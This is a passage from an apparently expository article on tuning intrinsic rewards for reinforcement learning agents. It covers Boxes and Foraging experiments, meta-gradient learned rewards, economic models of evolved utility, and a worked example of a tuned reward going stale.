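| Agent that tracks the worm's possible places | – | – | – | 115.3 |

The comparison with the fitness-based reward makes the winning reward look better than it should. The winning reward's score is about 375 times as high, but the fitness-based agent gets stuck. A few random actions might have freed it, but it took none, unlike the Q-learning agents in Boxes. Random behavior is a more informative baseline, and the winning reward beats it by a factor of almost seven in the short runs and about twelve in the long ones. Neither paper explains why the same weights did so much better in the long runs, at 74.5 worms per 1,000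 steps compared with about 41. The agent's estimates may need a long time to settle.

The last row of the table shows that a simple reward can partly make up for missing memory. The agent with the winning reward ate about 65% as many worms as the one that tracked the worm's possible locations. Some of the gap probably comes from wasted steps. The recency feature covers every action in every state, so the agent also earns reward for walking into a wall it hasn't walked into lately or trying to eat on an empty square.

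### What the Foraging reward contains

The winning reward contains two facts about the world: eating is worthwhile in every life, and food is more likely to be somewhere the agent hasn't looked recently. The second fact approximates the real rule that a new worm never appears where the agent ate the last one. The agent learns the rest, including the shape of the corridors, where each move leads, and what the eat action does. The order in which worms will appear is random, so no one can record it in advance.

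The weight on recency also reflects the agent's own limits. In the earlier planning test, on the same grid, the agent could see the worm, and a tuned reward brought no benefit once the agent could plan far enough ahead. A high weight on recency is useful to an agent that can't see the food and doesn't remember where it has looked.

This supports the part of Singh and colleagues' hypothesis that concerns the agent's make-up, which stays the same from life to life. They suggest that typical intrinsic rewards, such as those for novelty or surprise, often depend on the agent's internal state because of this constancy. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* also notes that a reward can depend on the learning system's own components, such as its memory.

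The experimenters supplied even more of the answer here than in Boxes. They reasoned that the agent needed to explore persistently, so they chose a feature that would make it do so, similar to one Richard Sutton had used in 1990. Sorg acknowledges that the features came from intuition. The search only had to find the ratio between two weights. It showed that recency should count for much more than eating, which the experimenters might not have guessed, but it couldn't have produced the recency feature itself.

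Both experiments also tested the winning rewards only in the kind of world they were selected in. Sorg and colleagues moved tuned rewards between two other small foraging worlds, and they still worked well, but those rewards used different features and weights. No one tested the winning Boxes reward in a world where boxes had stopped holding food, or the winning Foraging reward in one where worms reappeared in the same corridor.

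## Rewards learned by neural networks over whole lifetimes

In Boxes and Foraging, the experimenters chose the few facts the reward could depend on, and the search only set the numbers. Zheng and colleagues instead used a neural network with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, which computes the reward from everything that has happened in the agent's life so far. They wanted to know whether a reward is a good place to store learned knowledge, alongside usual places such as the policy, the value function and a model of the environment. They don't claim it is the best place, and they expect the best place to depend on the kind of knowledge a task requires.

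*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* compares learning a reward model to tuning a learning program's settings. It notes that a direct search would be inefficient because there are so many possible reward models and each takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Zheng and colleagues instead calculate how to change the reward network by tracing the agent's score back through its own learning.

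### Tracing the score back through the agent's learning

In these experiments, a lifetime consists of many episodes, each a separate attempt at a task. The agent's policy is a small neural network with parameters θ. It takes in only the current state and outputs a probability for each action. Its parameters start random in every lifetime and carry over from one episode to the next.

The reward network has parameters η. It reads the agent's history, including the states, the extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes, and outputs an intrinsic reward at each step. It is a recurrent network, which means that it keeps a running memory of what it has read. The agent learns from its output by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more probable when more reward follows it than expected. In simplified form, the update is

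$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G^{\text{in}}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, α is the learning rate, and G^in is the intrinsic reward from that step to the end of the episode, discounted by 0.9 per step. The extrinsic reward does not appear in the formula and affects the agent's learning only as an input to the reward network.

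The designer's objective is the lifetime return, the discounted sum of extrinsic rewards over all the episodes of a life:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[G^{\text{life}}\right], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1}$$

θ₀ is a random starting policy, 𝒯 is a task from the design environments, and τ is the history of a life of T steps. This is the optimal reward problem with η in place of a list of candidates. Unlike the objective in the founding experiments, this one discounts later events. With the chosen γ of 0.99, an extrinsic reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value, so the "lifetime" return mostly covers the next few hundred steps.

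To raise J, the method shifts η in the direction

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G^{\text{life}}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta \theta_t\,\right]$$

The last factor is how much the agent's parameters at time t would have changed if the reward network had been slightly different. The middle factor converts this into a change in the probability of the action the agent took, and the first factor is the extrinsic return that followed the action. Researchers call the product a meta-gradient because it is a gradient taken through the agent's gradient steps. Dabney and Barto had used the same chain rule on Q-tables in Hungry-Thirsty.

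Suppose that early in an agent's life, the reward network gives it 0.3 for reaching an object. The policy update makes the agent more likely to take the same path, and in the next episode it returns to the object and loses 0.8 by the designer's score. The meta-gradient traces this loss back to the 0.3, so the method lowers the reward the network gives in that situation.

An exact calculation would have to go back through the whole life, which can include thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues cut it off after N = 5 updates. The agent updates its policy every 4 to 16 steps, depending on the world, so five updates cover 20 to 80 steps, while the longest lives can last 500,000. Without a correction, the method would ignore any benefit that came after those five updates.

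The correction is a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V_φ, which reads the same history and learns to predict the extrinsic return for the rest of the life. Its prediction stands in for everything after the next n steps:

$$G^{\text{life},\phi}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\, r_{t+n} + \gamma^n\, V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

If V_φ predicts a higher score later in life for agents that have already tested an object, a reward that led an agent to test it gets credit immediately. The correction is only partial, because the calculation still ignores the influence of intrinsic rewards received more than five updates earlier.

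Training makes 200,000 changes to η, each averaged over 64 lives that run in parallel. With the published settings, this takes roughly 250 million steps of experience in the smallest world and a billion in the largest. Testing every Hungry-Thirsty candidate once also took about 250 million steps, although the gradient method tunes far more parameters.

The method builds on an earlier one from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018), which learned an intrinsic reward within a single lifetime. The agent learned one task from the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, while the method adjusted the intrinsic reward based only on the return within an episode. Nothing was passed to a new agent, so the intrinsic reward did not need to contain knowledge that an untrained agent could use.

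### What the rewards recorded in four worlds

The later study used four small grid worlds, each with its own mixture of constant and changing facts.

| World | Same in every life | Differs between lives | Episodes per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One invisible goal somewhere in four rooms | Where the goal is | 200 |
| Random ABC | Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, C between 0 and 0.5 | The exact values | 50 |
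| Key-Box | Boxes A, B and C, worth the same as above, open only for an agent with the key | The exact values | 5,000 |
| Non-stationary ABC | B is worth −0.5; A and C are worth 1 and −1, and swap every 250 episodes | At most, which of the two starts at 1 | 1,000 |

In Empty Rooms, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. Until the agent found the goal, the learned reward was high for squares it hadn't visited. After that, the reward was high for returning to the goal. The learned reward therefore reflected the fact that each design environment has exactly one goal. Agents learned faster with it than with a count-based bonus, a standard reward for visiting rarely seen states. Such bonuses kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it. The experimenters supplied only the history, and a reward for novelty emerged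 because it helped, whereas in Foraging they had supplied the recency feature that made the agent explore.

Random ABC tests whether a reward can make an agent accept a loss to gain information. An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. A is worth nothing on average, but it is worth more than C in 37.5% of lives, and an agent that has tried both and keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 per episode on average. Trying A once earns 0.25 less on average than going to C, and keeping to the better one afterwards makes up that loss in about two episodes.

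Agents with the learned reward came close to a hand-designed strategy of trying A, then C, then staying with the better one. In one life where A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1, the learned reward was highest for A in the first episode, for C in the second and for A again in the third. The learned reward for going to B was negative throughout.

This differs from Boxes, where the reward encoded what was true in every life and the value function encoded what was true in one. In Random ABC, the reward network's memory stores the rewards A gave in earlier episodes, which the policy does not receive directly. The network's parameters encode facts common to all lives, such as that B is never worth visiting. Its memory is reset at the start of each life and stores what the agent has since found out about A and C, so the learned reward can also reflect regularities within a lifetime.

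In Key-Box, the agent must pick up a key before it can open a box. The key is worth nothing in itself, and the agent, key and boxes move to random squares before every episode, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents that learned from the extrinsic reward alone never learned to open a box. The learned reward captured the need to get the key first, and agents that learned from it explored almost optimally. Picking up the key, which is only a means to the designer's objective, became rewarding in itself, as opening boxes did in the earlier experiments.

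In Non-stationary ABC, the reward also depended on time. A few episodes before each swap, it became negative for going to the object that was currently best. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly once the values changed. This probably helps because a policy-gradient agent that goes to A almost every time rarely tries C, so it is slow to discover that C has become better. The 250-episode interval between swaps was a regularity across environments because every training life had the same schedule. Under a different schedule, the penalty would come at the wrong time.

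Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When the reward network received only the current step as input, performance fell in all four worlds, because the network had no record of which squares or objects the agent had tried and couldn't base rewards on them. Training the network on the return of each episode instead of the whole life lowered performance in the three worlds with objects. If an agent tests A and loses 0.8, training on that episode's return alone will lower the reward for testing A. In Empty Rooms, finding the goal raises the score of the same episode, which may be why training on the whole life mattered less there.

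### "What" and "how"

The agents in these comparisons that learned from extrinsic rewards or standard exploration bonuses had no knowledge from earlier lives. The learned reward's advantage over them shows that it contained useful knowledge, but not that a reward is a good place to store it. To test this, Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that carry knowledge over in the policy. RL² trains a recurrent policy over many lives to maximize lifetime return, and the policy adapts to a new life through its memory. MAML learns initial parameters that let a policy adapt to a new task in a few updates.

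When nothing about the agent changed, RL² did better than the learned reward. Its policy could already navigate the grid and reach the objects in the first episode, whereas an agent with the learned reward began by moving at random. The two reached similar final performance, and MAML finished lower.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by the kind of knowledge each method stores. A policy records how to behave, and it affects behavior at once. A reward records what to aim for, and affects behavior only after the agent has learned from it. They expected the slower route to have an advantage when the details of behaving change, because an agent can learn a new way to reach the same aim. They tested this in Random ABC with new agents of three kinds:

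- one whose actions were reversed, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down;
- one with four additional actions for moving diagonally;
- one that learned by Q-learning, although the reward had been tuned for actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with a learned value function.

The learned reward helped agents with reversed actions, additional actions or a different learning method. RL² and MAML did poorly with reversed actions because their policies had come to depend on the original ones, and Zheng and colleagues could not apply either method to the other two kinds of agent. They attribute the learned reward's success to its dependence on changes in the agent's state rather than on the action that caused them. If reaching A earns a reward, an agent with reversed controls can still learn to get there by pressing "right" to go left.

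The test with reversed actions is less demanding for the reward than for the policies. An agent that starts with a random policy hasn't learned what "left" does, so reversing the labels makes its problem no harder. The learned reward was bound to work as well as before, provided it didn't depend on the labels. RL², however, had to overcome a strategy it had learned with the original labels. The other two tests are more informative, particularly the Q-learning result, which shows that a reward tuned for one kind of learner can still be useful to another, even though the best reward depended on the agent in Sorg's fishing experiments.

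The abstract describes these results as generalization to changes in the environment's dynamics, which is accurate in the sense that the same action led to a different square. But all three tests changed only the agent's controls or its learning method, not the facts about objects that the reward had captured. B was still never worth visiting, A was still uncertain, and their values still came from the same ranges. Zheng and colleagues did not test the Key-Box reward in a world where boxes open without a key, or the Random ABC reward in one where B had become the best object. The reward would still have favored getting the key or avoiding B, and the agent's ability to learn new behavior would have helped it pursue the wrong aim.

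### What later work has confirmed at larger scale

The four worlds are tiny, and no later work seems to have repeated the full set-up at a much larger scale, with a reward that depends on the agent's history and is tuned over the lifetimes of many new agents. The best evidence that the meta-gradient works in larger problems comes from the earlier, single-life method. Zheng and colleagues tested it in 2018 on 15 Atari games, with the screen image as input. Adding a learned intrinsic reward improved the agent's final performance in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine, relative to a human score. In 13 games, it also did better than a constant bonus for staying alive.

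The Atari comparison is somewhat biased toward the learned reward. For each game, the score reported with the learned reward was the best from up to 24 combinations of two extra settings, while the agents without it kept their default settings. A second set of tests avoided this problem by not tuning settings separately for each task. It used five simulated robots that received their extrinsic reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward clearly helped four of them, but a four-legged robot did worse with it. In three of the five tasks, agents that learned from the intrinsic reward alone did about as well as those that also received the extrinsic one, so the learned reward contained much of the information the task required. But each reward was learned alongside the one agent that used it, so these tests can't show whether it would have helped an agent starting from scratch.

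Scaling up is hard partly because differentiating through learning takes so much computation. The agent's update is already a gradient, so its derivative involves second derivatives, and a network with millions of parameters has trillions of them. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, write that most two-level methods either fail to scale for this reason or avoid second derivatives but need many more samples. They propose a method that doesn't use second derivatives, and prove that the number of samples needed to get within an error ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. The 2018 update also works only for agents that learn by policy gradient. Devidze replaces the agent's real learning process in the calculation with a simplified planner, which gives an update that any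 reinforcement learning agent can use.

The nearest success at scale comes from searching for learning rules instead of rewards. Metoyer cites two studies in which Oh and colleagues searched for the rule an agent uses to update itself. A rule found in toy environments also worked on Atari games. A later rule, found across many environments, outperformed existing rules on Atari and did well on benchmarks it had not seen. These results suggest that knowledge gathered over many lifetimes can carry over to larger problems, but a learning rule need not encode which objects or events are worth seeking.

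In work on language models, "intrinsic reward" usually means something simpler. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes rewards for improbable or novel output and rewards based on the model's confidence, and finds that most of them rely on fixed settings that may not suit other tasks or stages of training. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) uses a fixed formula to rank a model's answers by the size of the gradient each would produce in the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Singh and colleagues' distinction by counting the reward for a correct answer as extrinsic and the reward for correct formatting as intrinsic. In the last two papers, no outer search tunes the reward to help the model learn.

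Two papers from 2025 do have an outer search. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, an agent builds up a mathematical theory and gets an intrinsic reward based on how interesting each new item is. An evolutionary method searches for the interestingness-measuring program that leads to the most extrinsic reward in the long run, much as Niekum's method searched for rewards in Hungry-Thirsty. *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* trains a language model to write better reward functions, based on how well the resulting agents perform. The paper borrows the term "meta-gradient" for a human expert's sense of how changing a reward will change behavior, and hypothesizes that a language model can acquire the same sense.

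*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) makes the most direct claim about a large language model. Developers often fine-tune language models with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Chu adds the output of a second learned network to the reward model's score and fine-tunes an eight-billion-parameter model on the sum. Averaged over three runs, the fine-tuned model won 90.8% of comparisons on a benchmark judged by another language model, against 86.9% for the best alternative.

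Chu's published algorithm fits the added network to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then freezes it before fine-tuning begins. It never measures how well a model learns from the added reward, so the result is not evidence for the meta-gradient, even though Chu presents the method as having two levels, with fine-tuning as the inner loop.

Chu also tries to guarantee that the addition won't change which policy is best. The method is based on potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a fixed function of the state and leaves the best policies unchanged. Two-level methods often lack such a guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists none for a method that tunes the weight of a shaping reward. Chu's proof has a gap, however. It works only if the policy cannot affect the sum of the added rewards, but for a language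 model that sum depends on the finished response, which the policy produces.

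## Why knowledge is put into the goal, and what is lost in compressing it

A reward for opening boxes breaks Sutton and Barto's rule that a reward should convey only what to achieve. They worry that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them even if it loses the game. They would instead put prior knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value function.

Singh and colleagues reply that rewards containing useful prior knowledge exist, but that finding them takes an extensive search. The search tests whether agents that pursue a subgoal also reach the goal, before anyone relies on the reward. Someone who adds a bonus for the subgoal by hand is guessing that they will, and in many published examples they did not.

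Initial values can't fully replace a reward as a place to put knowledge, because learning overwrites them. Singh and colleagues cite Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's Q-table at values other than zero. An agent in Foraging has to keep exploring all its life, so such initial values can't help it for long.

This leaves open why the knowledge should go into the agent's goals rather than its beliefs. Economists have studied that question for human preferences.

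### When a taste makes up for a mistaken belief

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, much as a reward function does. If natural selection favors people with more descendants, it is puzzling that people want food and sex for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that valuing intermediate things such as eating can help an agent that doesn't fully understand its world's causes and probabilities, whereas an agent with full understanding would do best by valuing descendants alone.

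Their agent makes a single decision, to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. It has probability p if the agent accepts and q if it rejects. Both vary between situations, and the agent gets only a noisy signal about each. It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. The true advantage of accepting is Δ = p − q, and the agent's estimate of it is δ. Success gives the agent a utility of 1, and the act of accepting gives it a utility of y, so it accepts when y + δ is positive. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the y with the highest chance of success satisfies

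$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

When the agent is exactly undecided, the two choices should be equally good on average. If the agent already judges these close cases correctly, the best y is zero and it should value success alone. If it underrates the option in close cases, a positive y corrects the error.

In one of their examples, rejecting always succeeds one time in three. The chance of success from accepting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Its signal about rejecting is pure noise, also between 0 and 1, but the agent takes it at face value. The best y is then 1/3. The model implies these chances of success:

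| What the agent believes about rejecting | What it values | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the noise suggests | Success only | 0.500 |
| Whatever the noise suggests | Success, plus 1/3 for accepting | 0.525 |
| The truth | Success only | 0.556 |
| The truth | Success, plus 1/3 for accepting | 0.500 |

The taste for accepting recovers a little under half of what the agent loses through its mistaken belief. It can't recover the rest because it shifts every decision by the same amount, whereas an agent that knew the truth would ignore the noise. The taste would harm that agent by making it accept every time.

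The result depends on the assumption that evolution cannot fit a separate rule to each kind of signal. If it could, it would build in correct beliefs and leave y at zero. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption with an example about carrots. Some people like carrots a little more than others, and selection favors the degree of liking that works out best, however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. Mutation would have to search a far larger space to build in a belief about vitamin A, its effects on the body and their effects on reproduction. This argument about what mutation can reach is not a theorem, and it is weaker for an engineer, who can copy a trained network into every new agent.

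### Why offspring are a poor teacher

The agent in that model never learns. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies one that does. It faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoff probabilities. He shows that individuals whose utility reflects the expected offspring from each outcome can adapt quickly to any set of probabilities with a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about the probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is evolutionarily optimal for every set of probabilities must act as if it contained this utility function. Evolution thus sets the value of each outcome, and individuals learn how likely each outcome is.

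This utility function differs from a count of one's own children, which gives far too little information. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each option once, keeps the more productive one and settles ties by a coin toss will choose A only two-thirds of the time. To choose A 95% of the time, it would need about 11 trials of each option, which would produce about 33 offspring.

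An individual with a built-in preference for A always chooses correctly and has 5/3 offspring on average. One who has to experiment has 14/9 on average after the trials. Over ten generations, this small difference would roughly double the first type's numbers relative to the second's. This assumes that A remains the better option throughout.

Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theory, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behavior. This objection is about how humans actually evolved, so the result about bandits could hold even if Vromen is right.

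### What evolution fixes and what it leaves to the individual

Robson and Robalino use foraging to explain what evolution fixes and what it leaves people to decide. Suppose each mix of foods has had the same effect on fertility for a very long time, but the best places to find each food keep changing. Evolution can then build the effect on fertility into people's tastes and leave them to decide where to forage and how to divide their time. If the places had stayed the same too, evolution could have fixed those choices as well.

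Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary paper, turn this division into a theorem. They treat natural selection as if it were a designer, called Nature, that picks a utility function for each individual. Nature has information s about lasting features of the world, while the individual has local information t. The individual picks an action x, and the number of offspring y depends on x and on an unknown state of the world. Rayo and Robson prove that a utility function of the form

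$$U = y + \alpha(x, s)$$

leads the individual to the action that would be best for someone who knew both s and t, although the individual never learns s. They also prove that valuing offspring alone fails to do this except by coincidence.

The proof assumes that higher values of s and t both make higher states more likely, and that a higher state makes it worthwhile to do more of every action. It also assumes that returns diminish and that actions don't undermine one another. Unlike the agent in Samuelson and Swinkels, this individual draws correct conclusions from what it observes and lacks only s.

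Rayo and Robson work out a case in which offspring fall with the square of the distance between the action and the state. The best utility function is then

$$U = y - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(x - s)^2$$

where λ is Nature's share of the total precision of the information. To put numbers on it, suppose x is the amount of food to store for winter. Nature's information points to 10 units, the individual's points to 4, and Nature's is three times as precise, so λ is 0.75. Someone who knew everything would store 8.5 units. An individual who valued offspring alone would store 4. The second term in the formula pulls the choice toward 10, and the individual stores exactly 8.5.

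They illustrate the role of precision with a hike across Baffin Island, where rivers are more dangerous overall than polar bears but hikers worry more about bears. There are few good reasons to approach a bear, and ancestral experience with large carnivores is a reliable guide. People often have good reasons to cross a river, so they evolved to rely more on their own judgment in deciding whether to cross.

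In this model, knowledge can be stored equally well in the goal or in beliefs. An individual born knowing s could value only offspring and choose just as well. Rayo and Robson set that possibility aside as unrealistic and suggest that evolution's use of tastes may be a harmless historical accident.

These models correspond fairly well to the reward experiments. Nature's information resembles the regularities across environments, and the individual's information resembles the regularities within a lifetime, though agents in Boxes had to learn the regularities within a lifetime by trial and error. The Foraging agent is closer to the agent in Samuelson and Swinkels, because its reward made up for a faulty model of the world.

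### How much a winning reward can record

In the economic models, a taste can be any number. The searches in Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes chose from finite lists, which limits how much the choice can record. If W is the winning reward, E is everything that could vary about the design environments, and N is the number of candidates, then

$$I(W;E) \;\le\; H(W) \;\le\; \log_2 N$$

I(W; E) is the information about E gained by learning W, and H(W) is the uncertainty beforehand about which reward will win. Both are measured in bits, and they give the limits of about 12 bits for Hungry-Thirsty (log₂ 3,240 = 11.7) and 16 bits for Boxes (log₂ 54,000 = 15.7).

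The actual amount is probably lower, because the choice between close candidates depends partly on luck in the simulated lives, and a choice between candidates that produce the same behavior records nothing about the world. In Foraging, only the direction of the pair of weights matters, so a search that distinguished directions one degree apart would have 360 options and could record at most 8.5 bits.

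For comparison, a table that lists one of six actions for each of the 144 states in Hungry-Thirsty takes up to 372 bits. A table of the most likely next state for every state and action takes about 6,200 bits. Shorter descriptions are possible because the same rules of movement apply in most squares, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

The limits also leave out what the experimenters contributed by choosing the reward's inputs. They mean little for the neural-network rewards of Zheng and colleagues. Ten thousand 32-bit parameters could hold 320,000 bits, so those rewards are not compressed in the sense of being small. But whatever the network has stored can still affect the agent's learning only through the one number the agent receives at each step.

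### What the number leaves out

In Hungry-Thirsty, drinking matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat. But a search over rewards might find the same thirst penalty in a world where thirst itself lowered the designer's score. The reward specifies a penalty of 0.04 per step for thirst, but not the reason for it.

The reward also doesn't contain enough information to recover the facts about the environment. The chance that thirst returns on a given step could be any number between 0 and 1, but there are only 3,240 candidate rewards, so at least one of them must be the best choice for infinitely many environments. Knowing the agent, its lifetime and the list of candidates narrows down the possible environments but doesn't identify one.

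Another example from Samuelson and Swinkels shows the same loss in a formula. Suppose the option's true advantage averages a when the agent estimates no advantage, and rises by b for each unit of estimated advantage. The best utility for accepting is then

$$y = \frac{a}{b}$$

Different worlds can have the same y, so someone who knew only y could not tell them apart. For example, y is 0.2 both when a is 0.1 and b is 0.5 and when a is 0.2 and b is 1, although in the second case the hidden advantage is twice as large and the agent's estimates are a better guide to the truth.

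Even the sign of a taste can be misleading. In the same example, an agent may overrate the option on average and still do best with a positive y, because only the close calls matter. A taste of zero doesn't mean an action is worthless, either. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate taste for courtship.

The reward also omits the conditions under which the number is right. A penalty of 0.04 suits a Q-learning agent that lives for 75,000 steps in a world where thirst returns after about ten steps, but the reward depends only on hunger and thirst. A designer can restore some of these conditions by giving the reward more inputs, and Samuelson and Swinkels think evolution has done something similar. Their example is a taste for steak, which affects both the decision to go hunting and the decision to eat a steak already there.

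People can judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, but they are much worse at judging whether they can safely skip a meal, because famine can follow many good years. A strong taste for steak would send them on reckless hunts, and a weak one would let them pass up food they need. Evolution can do better by giving people a moderate taste for steak and added discomfort at leaving one uneaten when it is in sight. Seeing the food then marks a situation in which the person's beliefs deserve less trust. The drawback is inner conflict, as when someone orders the steak and wishes they had never entered the restaurant.

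A reward's form determines whether it records how certain the knowledge behind it was. The 0.04 has no margin of error, so a penalty that won easily looks the same as one that won by luck. In Rayo and Robson's formula, the weight on Nature's information reflects certainty, but only as a ratio. The weight is 3 whether the precisions of Nature's information and the individual's are 3 and 1 or 30 and 10. It also stays fixed when the individual learns more. If the individual's information about winter became nine times as precise, the best amount to store would be 5.5 units, but the same utility function would still lead to 8.5.

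### A reward and a world model as stores of knowledge

A world model is an agent's record of what its actions lead to, like the one the Foraging agent built from counts. It holds both the link between an action and its result and the evidence for that link. Four successes in 10 attempts and 400 in 1,000 give the same estimate, but the counts show that the estimate is far more reliable in the second case. Every further attempt tests and corrects the estimate.

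A reward isn't a prediction, so experience can't prove it wrong. In the step condition of Boxes, agents could open empty boxes for 10,000 steps without changing the reward for opening them. An agent that relied on counts would have concluded from the same experience that boxes contain no food, just before food appeared in them. The reward helped because the agent's own experience couldn't change it. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about famine. Even many generations of plenty don't rule out famine next year, and nobody can learn this quickly enough from their own life.

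A world model could also hold such knowledge, as a starting belief so strong that a few thousand empty boxes would hardly change it. The agent would then keep the reason for opening boxes along with the habit. Samuelson and Swinkels' argument about carrots explains why evolution might struggle to supply such beliefs, but it doesn't show that engineers would struggle too. Zheng and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they compared learned rewards with learned policies, not with world models.

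Testing a model against experience doesn't correct every error. The Foraging agent updated its model at every step and still expected food in the wrong place, because the model couldn't represent the rule that the next worm appears somewhere else.

### How literally to take "compressed knowledge"

In Rayo and Robson's theorem, the utility function contains Nature's information, because s appears in the formula. No such theorem covers the reward searches, where the only guarantee is that the optimal reward scores at least as well as the fitness-based one. Singh and colleagues' experiments support the hypothesis that the optimal reward also captures regularities across environments.

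Some numbers in a winning reward may help because of how the experimenters set up the agent, and have little to do with facts about the environments, such as where food comes from. For example, the small negative reward for hunger in Boxes encourages exploration because the agents' Q-tables start near zero. If the tables started at high positive values, untried actions would look better even without the penalty.

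A direct test would repeat the same search in several sets of environments that differ in only one fact, and check whether the winning reward changes with that fact. The two conditions in Boxes come close to this test, and they produced different winning rewards. But agents in the step condition also lived twice as long, so the delay in the food may not be the only cause of the difference.

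## How a tuned reward goes stale and misdirects behavior

In the optimal reward problem, the reward stays fixed once the search has chosen it. If the environment later changes, agents keep learning from a reward that suited the old one. A tuned reward is stale if it is still in use after a regularity it records no longer holds.

### How the failure happens

A reward for opening boxes could go stale in five steps:

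1. Closed boxes hold food in every design environment.
2. Agents that earn a reward for opening boxes eat more, so the search selects such a reward.
3. Some time after the search, boxes stop holding food, or hold it less often.
4. The reward for opening a box stays the same, because it depends on whether the box is half-open and not on what is inside.
5. The agent finds that opening boxes still earns reward, and learns to do it well.

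The agent learns correctly throughout. Its value function reflects part of the change, because the agent no longer gets the reward for eating from the boxes. But the reward never included the reason for opening them, so the agent can't discover that the reason no longer holds. Whether it stops opening boxes depends on how large the bonus is compared with what it could earn elsewhere.

### An agent with two sources of food

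An example with invented numbers makes this precise. An agent can repeat either of two loops any number of times. In loop A it opens a box, which takes 4 steps, earns a bonus b, and yields food with probability p. In loop B it gathers food in the open, which takes 10 steps and always succeeds. Each item of food adds 1 to both the designer's objective and the agent's reward.

| | Food per step | Reward per step |
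|---|---|---|
| Loop A (boxes) | p/4 | (p + b)/4 |
| Loop B (gathering) | 1/10 | 1/10 |

By the designer's objective, boxes are better as long as p is above 0.4. The agent compares rewards instead, so it prefers boxes as long as p is above 0.4 − b. (These thresholds compare averages per step. Discounting by 0.99 per step would only lower the 0.4 to about 0.39.)

Suppose p was 0.9 in the design environments. Boxes then gave more than twice as much food per step as gathering, and the bonus helped new agents discover them sooner. With any positive bonus, an agent that has finished learning prefers boxes in these environments, so the search sets the size of b by its effect on learning. The search doesn't take into account the damage a large bonus would do if p fell, because p never falls in the design environments.

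With a bonus of 0.3, a fall in p has these effects:

| Chance of food in a box | Food per step from boxes | Reward per step from boxes | What the agent chooses | Food lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.300 | Boxes | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.150 | Boxes | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.125 | Boxes | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.100 | Either | Up to 0.075 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.075 | Gathering | 0 |

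The agent keeps opening boxes until p has dropped to 0.1. At that point it gets 0.025 items of food per step, while gathering would get it 0.1. The loss is largest just before the agent switches to gathering, and disappears afterwards. The agent would therefore get more food if boxes became completely empty than if one in eight still held food, because it would switch. With a bonus of exactly 0.4, empty boxes earn the same reward as gathering, so the agent never has a reason to switch. With a higher bonus, it keeps opening empty boxes and gets no food.

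The example also shows what limits the damage. An agent that chooses boxes must be earning at least 1/10 per step from them, so

$$\frac{p+b}{4} \ge \frac{1}{10} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{10} - \frac{p}{4} \le \frac{b}{4}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the food lost per step, and the right side is the bonus earned per step. The same argument works for any reward that adds a bonus to the designer's objective. Once the agent has found the best behavior for the combined reward, the most it can lose on the designer's objective is the extra bonus this behavior earns. So a small bonus does little harm when it goes stale, but winning bonuses are not always small. In Foraging, the weight on recency was more than six times the weight on eating.

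### Why more learning does not help

In the example, the error is in the goal, so an agent that learns better collects less food. Suppose p is 0.15 and b is 0.3. A beginner that spends half its steps on each loop gets about 0.069 items of food per step. With practice, it finds that boxes earn slightly more reward, 0.1125 per step against 0.1, and spends all its time on them. Its reward per step rises by about 6%, while its food per step falls by about 45%, to 0.0375.

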